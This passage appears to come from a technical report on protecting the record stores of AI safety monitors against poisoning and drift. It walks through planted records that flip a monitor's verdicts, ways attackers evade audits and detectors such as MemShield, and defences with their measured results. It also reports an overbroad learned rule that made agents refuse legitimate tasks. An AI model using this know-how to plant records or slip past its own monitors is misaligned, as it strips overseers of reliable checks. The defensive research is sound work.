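If 100 later cases are relevant, and 50 cite only the new decision while 20 cite both, D is 0.30. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools, has a D of 0.33, compared with an average of about 0.1 for decisions that year. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 ruling that upheld segregation, has a D of 0.03.

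Average disruption fell steeply during the nineteenth century and levelled off during the twentieth. Lee and colleagues suggest that one cause is the volume of precedent. The number of published cases grew roughly as the population to the power 1.74, so when the population doubled, the number of cases rose about 3.3-fold. Judges facing that much material may find it easier to follow established lines. Another proposed cause is political polarisation, which may make precedent a safer basis for a decision. Federal courts broke with precedent more often in the 1870s, after the Civil War, and the US Supreme Court did so in several later periods.

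The law can still change when there are fewer sharp breaks. D measures patterns of citation, not what the opinions decide. In the ten-step example, each new verdict relies on the one before it, so a line of opinions built that way could score as highly continuous while the rule moved from 0 to 1.0. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor's standards are stable just because it follows its own past verdicts.

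### Which legal devices a monitor could copy

Courts have ranks, published reasons, opposing parties and the power to overrule, all of which a similarity search lacks unless its designers build them in. Designers could add some equivalent of most of these, and researchers have already tried parts of several.

| Legal device | Possible equivalent in a monitor | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
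| Limits on which decisions become authority | Only reviewed cases count as examples | CaseLaw admits new cases in audited batches, and agents in Xiong and colleagues' tests did better when they stored only correct results |
| Ranks of courts | A person's ruling outweighs a model's | Di Florio and colleagues formalised ranks without testing them in a running system |
| Overruling | Relabelling records after a policy change | CaseLaw kept most of its accuracy this way |
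| Published reasons | Reasoning stored with each label | AgentAuditor's accuracy depended heavily on it |
| Distinguishing | Exceptions written into records | Membrane's paired conditions greatly reduced false blocks |
| Opposing parties | Separate models argue for allowing and for blocking | Class-RAG retrieves examples for both sides, but nobody argues |

The limit on authority may be the most useful of these. A court can resolve thousands of disputes without making each one a guide for the next, and US appeals courts deliberately make most of their opinions non-binding. A monitor could likewise log every verdict for audit but search only a small set of approved cases, which would break the chain in the ten-step example.

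Choosing which cases to approve can introduce bias. *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (Varsava, 2024) found that federal appeals courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges, with other factors held constant. Since only published opinions bind, these differences affect whose reasoning shapes the law. Operators who select founding cases would need to check for similar patterns, such as approving mostly cases from one department or reviewer.

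Ranks are useful when stored verdicts conflict. Di Florio and colleagues give an example about stolen trade secrets. Two factors favour the plaintiff, who took security measures and was deceived by the defendant. Two others favour the defendant, because the product can be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
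|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | plaintiff |
| 2 | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| 3 | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | undecided |

Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as case 1, which the plaintiff won. It is also at least as strong for the defendant as case 2, which the defendant won, so the facts alone can't decide case 3. Common law courts resolve such conflicts by following the higher court's decision, or the more recent one if the courts are equal. If the English Court of Appeal had decided case 1 and the High Court, which ranks lower, had decided case 2, the plaintiff would win case 3.

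Di Florio and colleagues build court ranks, dates and overruling into a formal logic for checking whether an AI classifier's predictions respect precedent. A monitor could weight its records by origin in a similar way, assigning ranks to policy staff, ordinary reviewers and language models. But it would need a reliable list of factors for every case. CaseLaw's structured descriptions are a step towards this, but they are meant to improve search and don't mark which facts favour which verdict.

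Reviewers can easily overrule one record, but it is harder to overrule a whole line of them. If reviewers relabelled the founding email at 0 as "block", the copies from 0.1 to 1.0 would still be labelled "allow" and would continue to support each other. Courts have a similar problem with decisions that relied on an overruled case, but lawyers can trace those decisions through citations. A monitor can trace the affected records only if each record lists the earlier ones that produced it.

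Opposing parties are probably the hardest feature of courts to copy. A litigant has a reason to look for a precedent that the other side left out, or a fact that distinguishes the case from earlier ones. When an office agent proposes an email that would expose someone's data, the user wants it sent, and the person whose data is at risk usually doesn't know about it. A second model could argue on that person's behalf, but if it shared the monitor's training, it might overlook the same fact the monitor did.

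Courts and monitors also differ in speed. American courts took two centuries to produce the four million opinions that Lee and colleagues studied, which left time for appeals, academic criticism and changes of judge. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would give its monitor that many cases in about 13 months. A drift of ten small steps that might take courts decades could happen in one afternoon, before anyone had looked at the first step.

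## How can a store be protected against bad records?

A bad record changes a verdict only if the store accepts it, a search retrieves it and the monitor follows it. Designers can put a safeguard at each of these points, and researchers have tested several. Some methods also guarantee mathematically that a stated number of bad records cannot change a verdict. Most of these safeguards also hold back honest corrections.

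### Holding new cases back

The simplest safeguard is to delay adding new records to the store. CaseLaw holds new cases in a separate repository outside the search index, so they can't influence any verdict while they're there. Moderators audit the repository at irregular intervals, and any batch with less than 95% agreement stays there to be corrected and reviewed again.

Lu and colleagues did not test this procedure against planted records. By the earlier arithmetic, an audit of 100 records from a batch of 1,000 would almost never reject the batch because of 12 planted ones. This is due more to the pass mark than to the sample size. The audit has a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12, but under the 95% rule one disagreement is not enough to reject the batch. After each disagreement, moderators could instead check the records most similar to the disputed one. If that record was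 planted, they would probably find the other 11, because planted records have to be close to the same target case to work together. Honest errors in 2% of the batch would add about two such searches per audit.

Holding cases back means the monitor keeps making the same mistake until the next audit. Moderators can still edit the store directly, but those edits skip the audit.

### Testing a rule before storing it

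Checking labels would not have prevented the failure that Noor and Jiang caused in SED, because the judge labelled the attack correctly and only the resulting rule was too broad. They tried two remedies. One follows Membrane's paired records and gives the model that writes the rule a similar harmless example alongside the attack. A person has to choose that example. The other remedy is an automatic check on the breadth of each proposed rule, in four steps:

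1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same type as the attack, such as adding one colleague, adding several at once or inviting someone from outside. It sees only the proposed rule and the attack, not the tasks used for evaluation.
2. A conventional program checks whether the rule restricts actions such as adding or inviting people without considering who asked for them. A language model also judges whether the rule would refuse the eight requests. Either result is enough to class the rule as too broad.
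3. The model that wrote a broad rule has to narrow it. The new version must still cover the original attack but make an exception for requests that come directly from an authorised user. The system then tests the rule again and allows at most two rounds of narrowing.
4. The system stores the narrowed rule if it still detects the original attack and no longer counts as broad. If no version meets both conditions, the system stores the narrowest one that still detects the attack and logs the case.

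The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks that two agents completed:

| Condition | Nemotron | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth check | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

The original injection failed in all 60 attempts under every condition, so neither remedy visibly weakened the defence. The results don't show which remedy is better overall, because the difference on Nemotron is only three tasks out of 50 and the order reverses on GPT-OSS-120B. The breadth check helped more with requests to add many people at once, though. Nemotron completed these in 8 of 10 repetitions with the check and in 3 of 10 with the matched example, perhaps because one example can't cover every variant.

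In the Nemotron runs with the check, SED proposed 25 rules, of which 15 were already narrow enough, 9 were narrowed and 1 stayed broad. The broad rule still went into the store because the fourth step never discards a rule. An operator more worried about false blocks could hold such rules for a person to review. Noor and Jiang also suggest testing how a new rule changes the agent's behaviour before storing it permanently, since even a correctly limited rule can lead to refusals.

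The check catches rules that block too much but not records that allow too much. An equivalent check for a proposed "allow" record would generate harmful requests that resemble the permitted one and test whether the record would make the monitor allow them.

### Scoring the source and the content

AM-Sentry, a defence for office assistants, has a language model score each candidate memory before the assistant saves it. Torres and colleagues tested three policies of increasing strictness. The middle one combines four scores between 0 and 1:

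usefulness = 0.6 × future value + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The type score runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and the origin score runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The assistant saves the memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted outsider, whose origin score is 0.2, has a risk of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the assistant rejects it. If the same outsider sends a new email address for a colleague, the message counts as contact information, which has a type score of 0.1, and its risk is 0.08. If the model considers the address essential, the address has a usefulness of at least 0.6 even if its reliability is zero, so the assistant saves it. A false change of address was one of the attacks that Torres and colleagues described. With GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the assistant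 still saved at least 70% of planted memories under this policy.

The strictest policy uses seven scores. It rejects outright anything that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully, and a second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This reduced the share of planted memories saved to an average of 15% with three of the language models, but the share was 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the protection depends on the model that does the checking.

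A safety monitor couldn't use this checklist unchanged. Every record in its store is there to influence later verdicts, so the monitor can't treat that influence as suspicious in itself. The checklist also gives lower scores to information that contradicts existing memories, and corrections usually contradict them.

### Proving where a record came from

Sharma argues that no filter based only on content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text that contains a false claim. The formal proof is less general than this, since a filter that rejected every record would block every attack. But the practical point is sound, because planted text that read like ordinary company policy succeeded in every trial against a filter that looked for suspicious keywords, odd wording and unusual meaning.

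Sharma's own defence, SMSR, signs records instead. When a record arrives through an approved route, a server uses a secret key to compute a code from its text, session and time. The search ignores any record whose code doesn't match. Someone who breaks into the database can add text but can't sign it without the key. In trials, signatures reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without signatures.

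In a monitor, the signature would also have to cover the label and the similarity threshold, or an intruder could change "block" to "allow" without invalidating the signature. Signing records individually doesn't let the operator detect deletions, and Sharma assumes the attacker can't delete records. Changing the secret key, which Sharma recommends every 30 to 90 days, invalidates all older records unless the operator signs them again.

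A signature proves that a record came through an approved route, but not that its content is true. Even with signatures in place, attacks succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials when a legitimate user wrote the planted records.

### Giving unreviewed records less weight

Membrane can rank search results partly by each record's origin. It multiplies the record's similarity to the new prompt by a weight, which is 1.0 for reviewed records. Choi and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.1 for unreviewed records and repeated the attack in which someone writes directly to the store. The search retrieved no planted records, and false blocks fell from 32.1% to 10.8%, the same level as with a clean store.

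A weight of 0.1 amounts to a ban. Membrane converts cosine similarity to a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = (1 + cosine) / 2

A perfectly matching but unreviewed record therefore scores 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1. A reviewed record on an unrelated subject, with a cosine of 0, scores 0.5. An unreviewed record can outrank a reviewed one only if the reviewed record's cosine is below −0.8, which is very unusual for text embeddings. If the store has enough reviewed records to fill the search results, the search will almost never return an unreviewed one.

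The same rule delays urgent corrections. If an operator adds an example of a new abuse, it has no effect until someone marks it as reviewed. With a milder weight of 0.8, a close match with a similarity of 0.95 would score 0.76 and outrank any reviewed record with a cosine similarity below 0.52. The correction would then appear when the store has nothing else close to the new case, which is when it is most needed, but a planted record would appear then too. No single weight can separate the two, because both are new and unreviewed. The operator could immediately give full weight to records from a few senior staff, but anyone who took over one of their accounts could then add records at full weight too.

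Choi and colleagues tested the lower weight only on records written directly to the store. It might also stop bad lessons that arrive through normal learning, but only if Membrane doesn't count its own lessons as reviewed, in which case it can hardly learn while it is running.

### Re-examining what the search returns

A screen can remove suspicious records after retrieval, before the monitor uses them. Membrane's relevance filter does some of this, and it helps even without an attacker. Removing it raised the rate of missed harm on HarmBench from 9.1% to 12.7%. But the filter accounts for 64% of the text that Membrane's models read and 84% of the text they write.

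AM-Sentry's screen drops memories that are irrelevant, contain instructions, make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources or contradict trusted information. Combined with the strictest saving policy, it kept the average attack success rate below 12% with three of the language models and at 20% with Llama, and made the assistants only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

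*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) first checks who wrote each retrieved record, when, and in what context. In the paper's example, a search returns four records about whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. One writer produced three of them within four seconds, in the same session. Half of the six pairs are therefore close in time, there are only two writers for four records, and three-quarters of the records share a context. These measures give a combined score of 0.91, above the cutoff of 0.78, so the system flags the group without consulting a language model. If a group scores below the cutoff, a language model examines each record.

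On average, the language model alone caught 38% of poisoned groups. Adding the metadata check raised this to 99%, with false alarms on 9.6% of clean groups. Deshmukh and colleagues also report 68% fewer calls to the language model, but mostly because two-thirds of the test groups were poisoned and the metadata check flagged almost all of these without a call. The cutoff lets about 95% of clean groups through to the language model, so in ordinary use the reduction would be closer to 5%.

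MemShield isn't designed to catch a single planted record. When attackers varied the writer, timing and context together, it caught only 47% of poisoned groups. It could also mistake an honest correction for an attack. If a moderator adds a dozen examples of a new abuse in one afternoon, the records share an author, date and topic. If these records filled all four places in the search results, they would score even higher than the planted records in the sandwich example.

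Screens that look for agreement among records have a different weakness, because an attacker can plant records that agree with each other. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which A-MemGuard, a defence of this type, allowed 36.0% of attacks with three reworded copies of the planted text and 68.1% with five.

### Limiting what a record may authorise

SAFE-Mem is a memory for AI assistants that can store false or manipulative claims but limits how the assistant may use them. It sorts claims into five levels: descriptions, facts about someone, preferences, rules and permissions. Each claim also has an authority, which is the highest level its source can establish. A web page or email can establish only a description. Another person in a conversation can also establish facts about themselves, while the user can establish anything up to a permission. The claim's effective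 level is the lower of the two:

level = min(what the claim says, what its source can establish)

For example, an email might state that the finance department has approved sending invoices to a new address. The claim is a permission, but because of its source, the assistant can use it only as a description. The assistant can retrieve the claim if the user asks what the email said, but when it needs permission to send an invoice, SAFE-Mem excludes the claim before ranking the search results.

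Li and colleagues tested this defence on the collection of attacks that Dash and colleagues had built. It cut the attacks' success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. The score for remembering what users had explicitly asked the assistant to keep also rose, from 75.9% to 86.3% with GPT-5.6-terra. A cruder defence that withheld everything derived from outside sources stopped about as many attacks on that model but scored only 9.6% on requested memories.

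SAFE-Mem also limits which users a claim applies to. In a test on a health-records agent whose users shared one memory, planted records still led the agent to write code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of the targeted questions. None of that code ran, because a final check blocked patient identifiers that came only from another user's records. Giving each user a separate memory also prevented the attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem. A vendor whose clients share one monitor could use a similar limit to stop the monitor from approving one client's actions because of another client's labels.

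A gentler approach is to treat records as advice that can't determine the verdict. Membrane's guard treats them this way, yet poisoning still tripled its false blocks. In SAFE-Mem's more direct comparison, withholding a claim was safer than relying on the model to discount it. When Li and colleagues showed the model the withheld claims, labeled as mere descriptions, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. A monitor like CaseLaw can't treat records as advice because the records' votes determine its verdict.

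In a monitor, this approach would let a policy reviewer's label authorise an action, while an appeal or an agent's session would count only as a record of what someone had said or done. SAFE-Mem gives an assistant's output the same authority as the least authoritative source the assistant read while producing it. Under that rule, a monitor's verdict on a session containing an outside email could not become a permission for later sessions. This would stop the monitor from turning its own mistakes into precedents, but new permissions could be added only as fast as people could review them.

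SAFE-Mem can't judge whether a claim is true. A false claim from a user still carries the user's full authority, whether the user made a mistake or someone persuaded them to save it.

### Guarantees for a vote

Unlike attack tests, a certified bound can rule out a better attack, within its assumptions. This is because the bound holds whatever the bad records contain, as long as their number doesn't exceed a stated limit.

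When a monitor decides by a vote among the nearest records, each verdict is guaranteed to withstand a certain number of bad records, depending on the margin of the vote. Jia and colleagues extend this guarantee to a whole system by defining its certified accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any attack with a given number of bad records could cause. An operator can calculate a lower bound on certified accuracy from labelled test cases. If a monitor judges 90 of 100 cases correctly, and 60 of those verdicts have margins too wide for two bad records to overturn, its certified accuracy for two bad records is at least 60%.

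The guarantee also depends on how the monitor chooses which records vote. Jia and colleagues study a vote among all records within a fixed distance, where an inserted record doesn't push another out. An 11–5 vote of this kind would survive five inserted records instead of two, because the losing side would reach only ten votes. It would still survive only two changed labels, and some unusual cases might have no records close enough to vote.

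Using more neighbours can make classification harder to poison. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) reports that it did so for handwritten digits, but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

The margin calculation assumes that the attacker can't influence the voting rules. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* extends the guarantee to systems that choose the number of neighbours by testing different values on their own examples, which an attacker may have corrupted. A certificate for CaseLaw would similarly have to cover the labelled posts that set each record's threshold. The margin also guarantees only that the verdict won't change, not that it was correct to begin with.

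### Guarantees for a language model

When a language model reads all its records together, there is no vote margin to count. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that creates something similar by dividing the retrieved passages into groups and having the model answer once from each. A bad passage can therefore affect only its own group's answer. In one version, a program counts the keywords in these answers, and the model writes a final answer from the common ones without seeing the passages again.

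RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in a bad passage. The other correct answers might also stay correct under attack, but they have no such guarantee. The researchers assumed one bad passage among ten in their main tests, and the method can work only if useful good passages outnumber the bad ones.

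A monitor could apply the idea more simply by having the model answer "allow" or "block" based on each group of records separately, then counting the answers. But judging ten records separately would take ten model calls. It would also prevent the side-by-side comparison of safe and unsafe examples that Class-RAG uses.

SMSR, the system that signs its records, uses random sampling to defend against planted records that have valid signatures. It retrieves 20 records, answers from five drawn at random, and repeats the draw until it has five answers. A second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR uses the most common judgment.

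A single planted record has a 5/20 = 25% chance of appearing in each draw. Assuming the worst, that every draw containing it produces a malicious answer, the attacker needs it to appear in at least three of the five draws. The chance of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%.

The bound rises quickly with more planted records:

| Planted records among 20 | Chance that a draw contains at least one | Upper limit on attack success | Records to retrieve for a limit of 10% |
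|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

Sharma found that attacks with one planted record succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, which is within the bound. The method makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

The bound also depends on the second model recognising malicious answers, which is difficult without an answer key. It depends on resolving ties safely too, because with three possible judgments, two malicious answers out of five can tie for first place. A monitor with only two verdicts avoids both problems because it can count "allow" and "block" directly.

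Random sampling also suppresses honest corrections. If the store has only one correct record about a new harm, the chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is the same 10.4%. Adding more correct records would solve this, but an attacker can add more bad ones too, so the guarantee is useful only if something limits how many bad records one person can add. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and checking for near-duplicates.

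### The price of a fast correction

The faster a store accepts corrections, the less checking each one gets. The safeguards above mostly reduce the influence of records that are new, unreviewed or unsupported by other records, so they can also weaken urgent corrections, which are often all three.

If a new abuse appears 40 times a day and reviewing a correction takes two days, the monitor could miss 80 cases before the correction takes effect. Accepting corrections immediately could prevent those misses, but an attacker could use the same route to add a false "allow" record.

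One compromise would be to let an unreviewed record take effect immediately, but only to send similar cases to a person. The record would expire after two days unless a reviewer approved it. Moderators would have 40 extra cases a day to judge, and a planted record could not decide any verdict by itself. But if a planted record closely resembled a routine action that agents take 3,000 times a day, all 3,000 cases would go to the moderators, so the operator would also need to limit referrals per record. With a limit of 100 a day, the correction for the new abuse would still work in full, while a planted record could cause at most 200 unnecessary reviews before it expired. None of the researchers above tested this arrangement.

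## How can an operator notice that verdicts have moved, and undo it?

Some bad records will get past any safeguard, and a store can also drift without them. An operator may first notice a change in the block rate. Suppose a monitor blocked 2.9% of an agent's actions in January and 6.4% in June. Someone may have poisoned the store, but the monitor may also be working exactly as before while the agent attempts more harmful actions. A monitor that blocks 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones will block 2.9% of all actions when 1% are harmful, and 6.4% when 5% are harmful.

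### Four causes of the same symptom

Verdicts can move because the store, the judging model, the incoming cases or the policy has changed. To find out which, the operator changes one at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Rerun the same cases with an old copy of the store | The old verdicts return |
| Judging model | Rerun the same cases with the old model | The old verdicts return |
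| Incoming cases | Run old and new cases through one frozen copy of the monitor | The block rates differ |
| Policy | Have reviewers relabel old cases without seeing the old labels | The labels differ |

These comparisons are possible only if the operator keeps dated copies of the store, including its thresholds, and can still run the old model. They also need to cover combinations, because a new store and a new model can do more damage together than separately. In this invented example, the figures are rates of missed harm on the same cases:

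| | January store | June store |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 5% | 6% |
| June model | 5% | 8% |

If an operator restored only the January store, the rate would fall from 8% to 5% and they would blame the store. If they restored only the January model, it would fall to 6% and they would mostly blame the model. The full table suggests that the June store contains bad records and that the June model follows them more closely than the January model does. If the judge is a language model, the operator should also run each combination more than once, because its verdicts can vary even when nothing has changed.

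Changes in the incoming cases are easy to detect but hard to interpret. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes alarms that go off when a classifier's scores no longer look like those it was calibrated on. These alarms do not measure lost accuracy. The tests compared mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference set, so an alarm could just mean that more harmful prompts had arrived. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the observed shift on older cases whose correct labels are known and measuring the model's performance on them. It also separates real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. A monitor like CaseLaw could have such a fault if its extractor stopped transcribing audio.

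A monitor can also become less accurate without changing. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" for when a fixed AI judge agrees less with human reviewers as the cases or policies change. In their experiments, revising the judge's instructions based on human feedback could restore agreement, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere.

After a policy change, the operator needs new labels rather than a return to the old verdicts. When Xiaohongshu's new exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, a monitor that applied the exemptions correctly would have scored much worse against the old labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) treats disagreement with the operator's policy and changing traffic as separate reasons why safety classifiers fail.

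### A fixed set of cases with trusted labels

All these comparisons are easier with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with trusted human labels that the operator reruns regularly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses one to solve a related problem. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their chatbot's answers, and when the scores drop, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has changed. The anchors are old answers with fixed human ratings, which the chatbot can't affect, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge has changed.

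Li's system monitors the ordinary scores and the anchor scores separately. It attributes a change in scores to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the ordinary alarm or within a set number of items after it. This waiting period, called the guard window, is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the ordinary scores and may set off the ordinary alarm first.

In one test, Li silently replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five ordinary items, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With only 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

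A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the ordinary scores too. The system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. The chatbot had also become worse in half of these runs. The system does not report this separately, so an operator would have to check the chatbot again after fixing the judge.

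Checking the results frequently makes false alarms more likely. A common practice is to repeat an ordinary statistical test after every new score, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. On chatbot answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li avoids this problem with a calculation that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

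For a safety monitor, suppose the missed-harm rate on the anchors starts at 5% and the operator worries about a rise to 8%. The operator starts with a score of 1 and rechecks harmful anchors drawn at random. Each miss multiplies the score by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and each correct block multiplies it by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1,

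so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks. If the rate has risen to 8%, the score tends to reach 20 after about 370 rechecks.

Li's reasoning needs one change for a monitor whose store grows, because new cases can become records and so affect the monitor's verdicts on the anchors, whereas a chatbot's new answers never alter the judge. An anchor alarm therefore means something in the monitor has changed, but the operator needs an old copy of the store to tell whether it was the records or the model. The anchors must stay out of the store, or the monitor will find each one as its own nearest neighbour and appear to judge it perfectly.

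### Why a new model's scores may not convert to the old scale

If the judging model has changed, an operator can correct for it by adjusting the scores only if the new model still ranks cases in the same order. Suppose the old model gave one email a risk score of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the monitor blocked anything above 0.5. If the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.7, no new cutoff will block the first email and allow the second.

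Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such replacements on research proposals, with the same prompt before and after. They looked at which proposals each model placed in its top 30%:

| Replacement | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | More lenient overall |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | Different order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 93% of proposals got the same score |

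Some of that turnover is noise, since the same model also ranks proposals differently on a second pass. The replacement added a further 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no overall correction could restore the old standard. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion fitted to all the scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores moved.

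Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge on anchors before using it, which takes about 200 calls. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the operator should not deploy it. If the order has changed, the operator should rescore the old cases or keep the old model. The operator should adjust the scores only if the whole scale has shifted. Their cutoffs are provisional, and judging research proposals is a different task from judging safety, but an operator of a safety monitor would have the same reason to rejudge cases instead of converting scores.

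A voting monitor has an embedding model even if it has no judging model. Replacing the embedding model changes which records are closest to each case, so it can reorder cases in the same way even if every record stays the same.

### How many anchors it takes

The number of anchors depends on the size of the change the operator wants to detect. For a rise in missed harm from 5% to 8%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual formula gives

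n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 383.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. All 383 anchors must be harmful cases. On average, the monitor would miss about 19 of them at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and the operator would investigate at 27 or more misses. Measuring false blocks requires a separate set of harmless anchors, about 790 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

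An operator who reruns the same anchors can learn more by comparing individual verdicts than by comparing rates. Suppose 12 harmful anchors change from "block" to "allow" and one changes the other way. The number of misses rises by only 11, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards "allow" would happen less than one time in 500.

Random anchors are poor at detecting narrow poisoning. If an attack affects 0.5% of harmful cases, the chance that 383 random anchors include none of them is

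0.995³⁸³ ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

Even a set that includes affected cases will contain only about two on average. If both verdicts changed to "allow", misses would rise from 19 to 21, still well short of 27. An operator would need about 600 anchors for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, and about 12,000 to detect the half-point rise in the overall rate.

### Anchors near new records

An operator can look for narrow poisoning more efficiently by testing cases close to newly added records. In a vote among 16 neighbours, a new record can affect a case only if it is closer to the case than the current sixteenth neighbour is. If the monitor logs the distance to the sixteenth neighbour for every case it judges, the operator can list the past cases that a new record would affect and recount their votes. A person then needs to review only the cases whose verdict would change.

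The operator also needs new test cases, such as harmful variations on each recently added "allow" record, because past cases won't reveal a record planted for a kind of harm that hasn't come up yet. If the office monitor has just stored a record that allows sending invoices to a new supplier, the operator could test the same email with a lookalike address, an attached payroll file or an unknown recipient.

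These targeted anchors can't replace the random ones, because they are chosen from risky areas and their error rate doesn't measure the monitor's overall accuracy. Reviewers would also have to label them. Five test cases for each of 100 new records a day would mean 500 cases to label daily, so most operators would have to start with "allow" records from the least trusted sources. None of the studies discussed here measured how well such a scheme catches poisoning.

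### Blaming the model for a bad record

When a system misbehaves, its operator may suspect the model before the store. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this error the Misattribution Gap. They built a reporting system in which three AI agents share a searchable store of company documents. A planted document, written to look like ordinary compliance policy, led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited. The researchers then applied three existing methods for tracing failures to 64 cases that they knew the document had caused.

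One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The headline result of 64 out of 64 therefore describes only the first method, though none of the three reliably identified the document as the cause.

Retraining is the wrong remedy because the document is in the store, not the model's weights, and the retrained model retrieves it in the next session. Retraining might make a model less likely to follow such documents, much as safety training seems to have protected Class-RAG from some false "safe" labels, but any other model that uses the store could still retrieve the document.

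Ahad and colleagues also prove that a poisoned system can produce the same session logs as a misaligned model with a clean memory, so investigators who examine only the model and its logs may be unable to tell the two apart. Someone who can change the store can look for the responsible document by removing one document at a time and rerunning the task. Ahad and colleagues' version of this test starts with the most frequently retrieved documents. It found the responsible one in 21 of the 24 attacks where the harm could be reproduced, and it raised no false alarms in 14 clean scenarios.

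Removing one record at a time to see whether the verdict changes can miss bad records that work in combination. In the earlier example, four planted records could turn an 11–5 vote for "unsafe" into a 9–7 vote for "safe". Removing any one of them would bring back an "unsafe" neighbour and make the vote 8–8. If the remaining planted records were the closest matches, CaseLaw's tie-break would still give "safe", so the test would miss all four.

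### MemAudit's search for the responsible records

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine this kind of test with a search for contradictions. The system starts from harmful outputs that someone has already noticed. For each one, it removes each retrieved record in turn, reruns the case and measures how much the harm decreases. It also compares every record in the memory with similar ones, using a language model trained to recognise when two texts contradict each other. After putting both measures on a common scale, it ranks the records by

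suspicion = 0.6 × effect of removal + 0.4 × contradiction with neighbours,

and deletes those at the top of the list.

Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary queries. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 0% on a question-answering agent and from 83.3% to 0% on a shopping agent. Deleting the same number of records at random left the rates at 74% and 87.3%. Both tests were necessary, since on the question-answering agent the attack still succeeded 32% of the time with only the removal test and 46% with only the contradiction test.

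The perfect scores depend heavily on the weight of 0.6. The rate on the question-answering agent fell only to 34% with a weight of 0.4 and to 29% with 0.8. An operator investigating an unfamiliar attack wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

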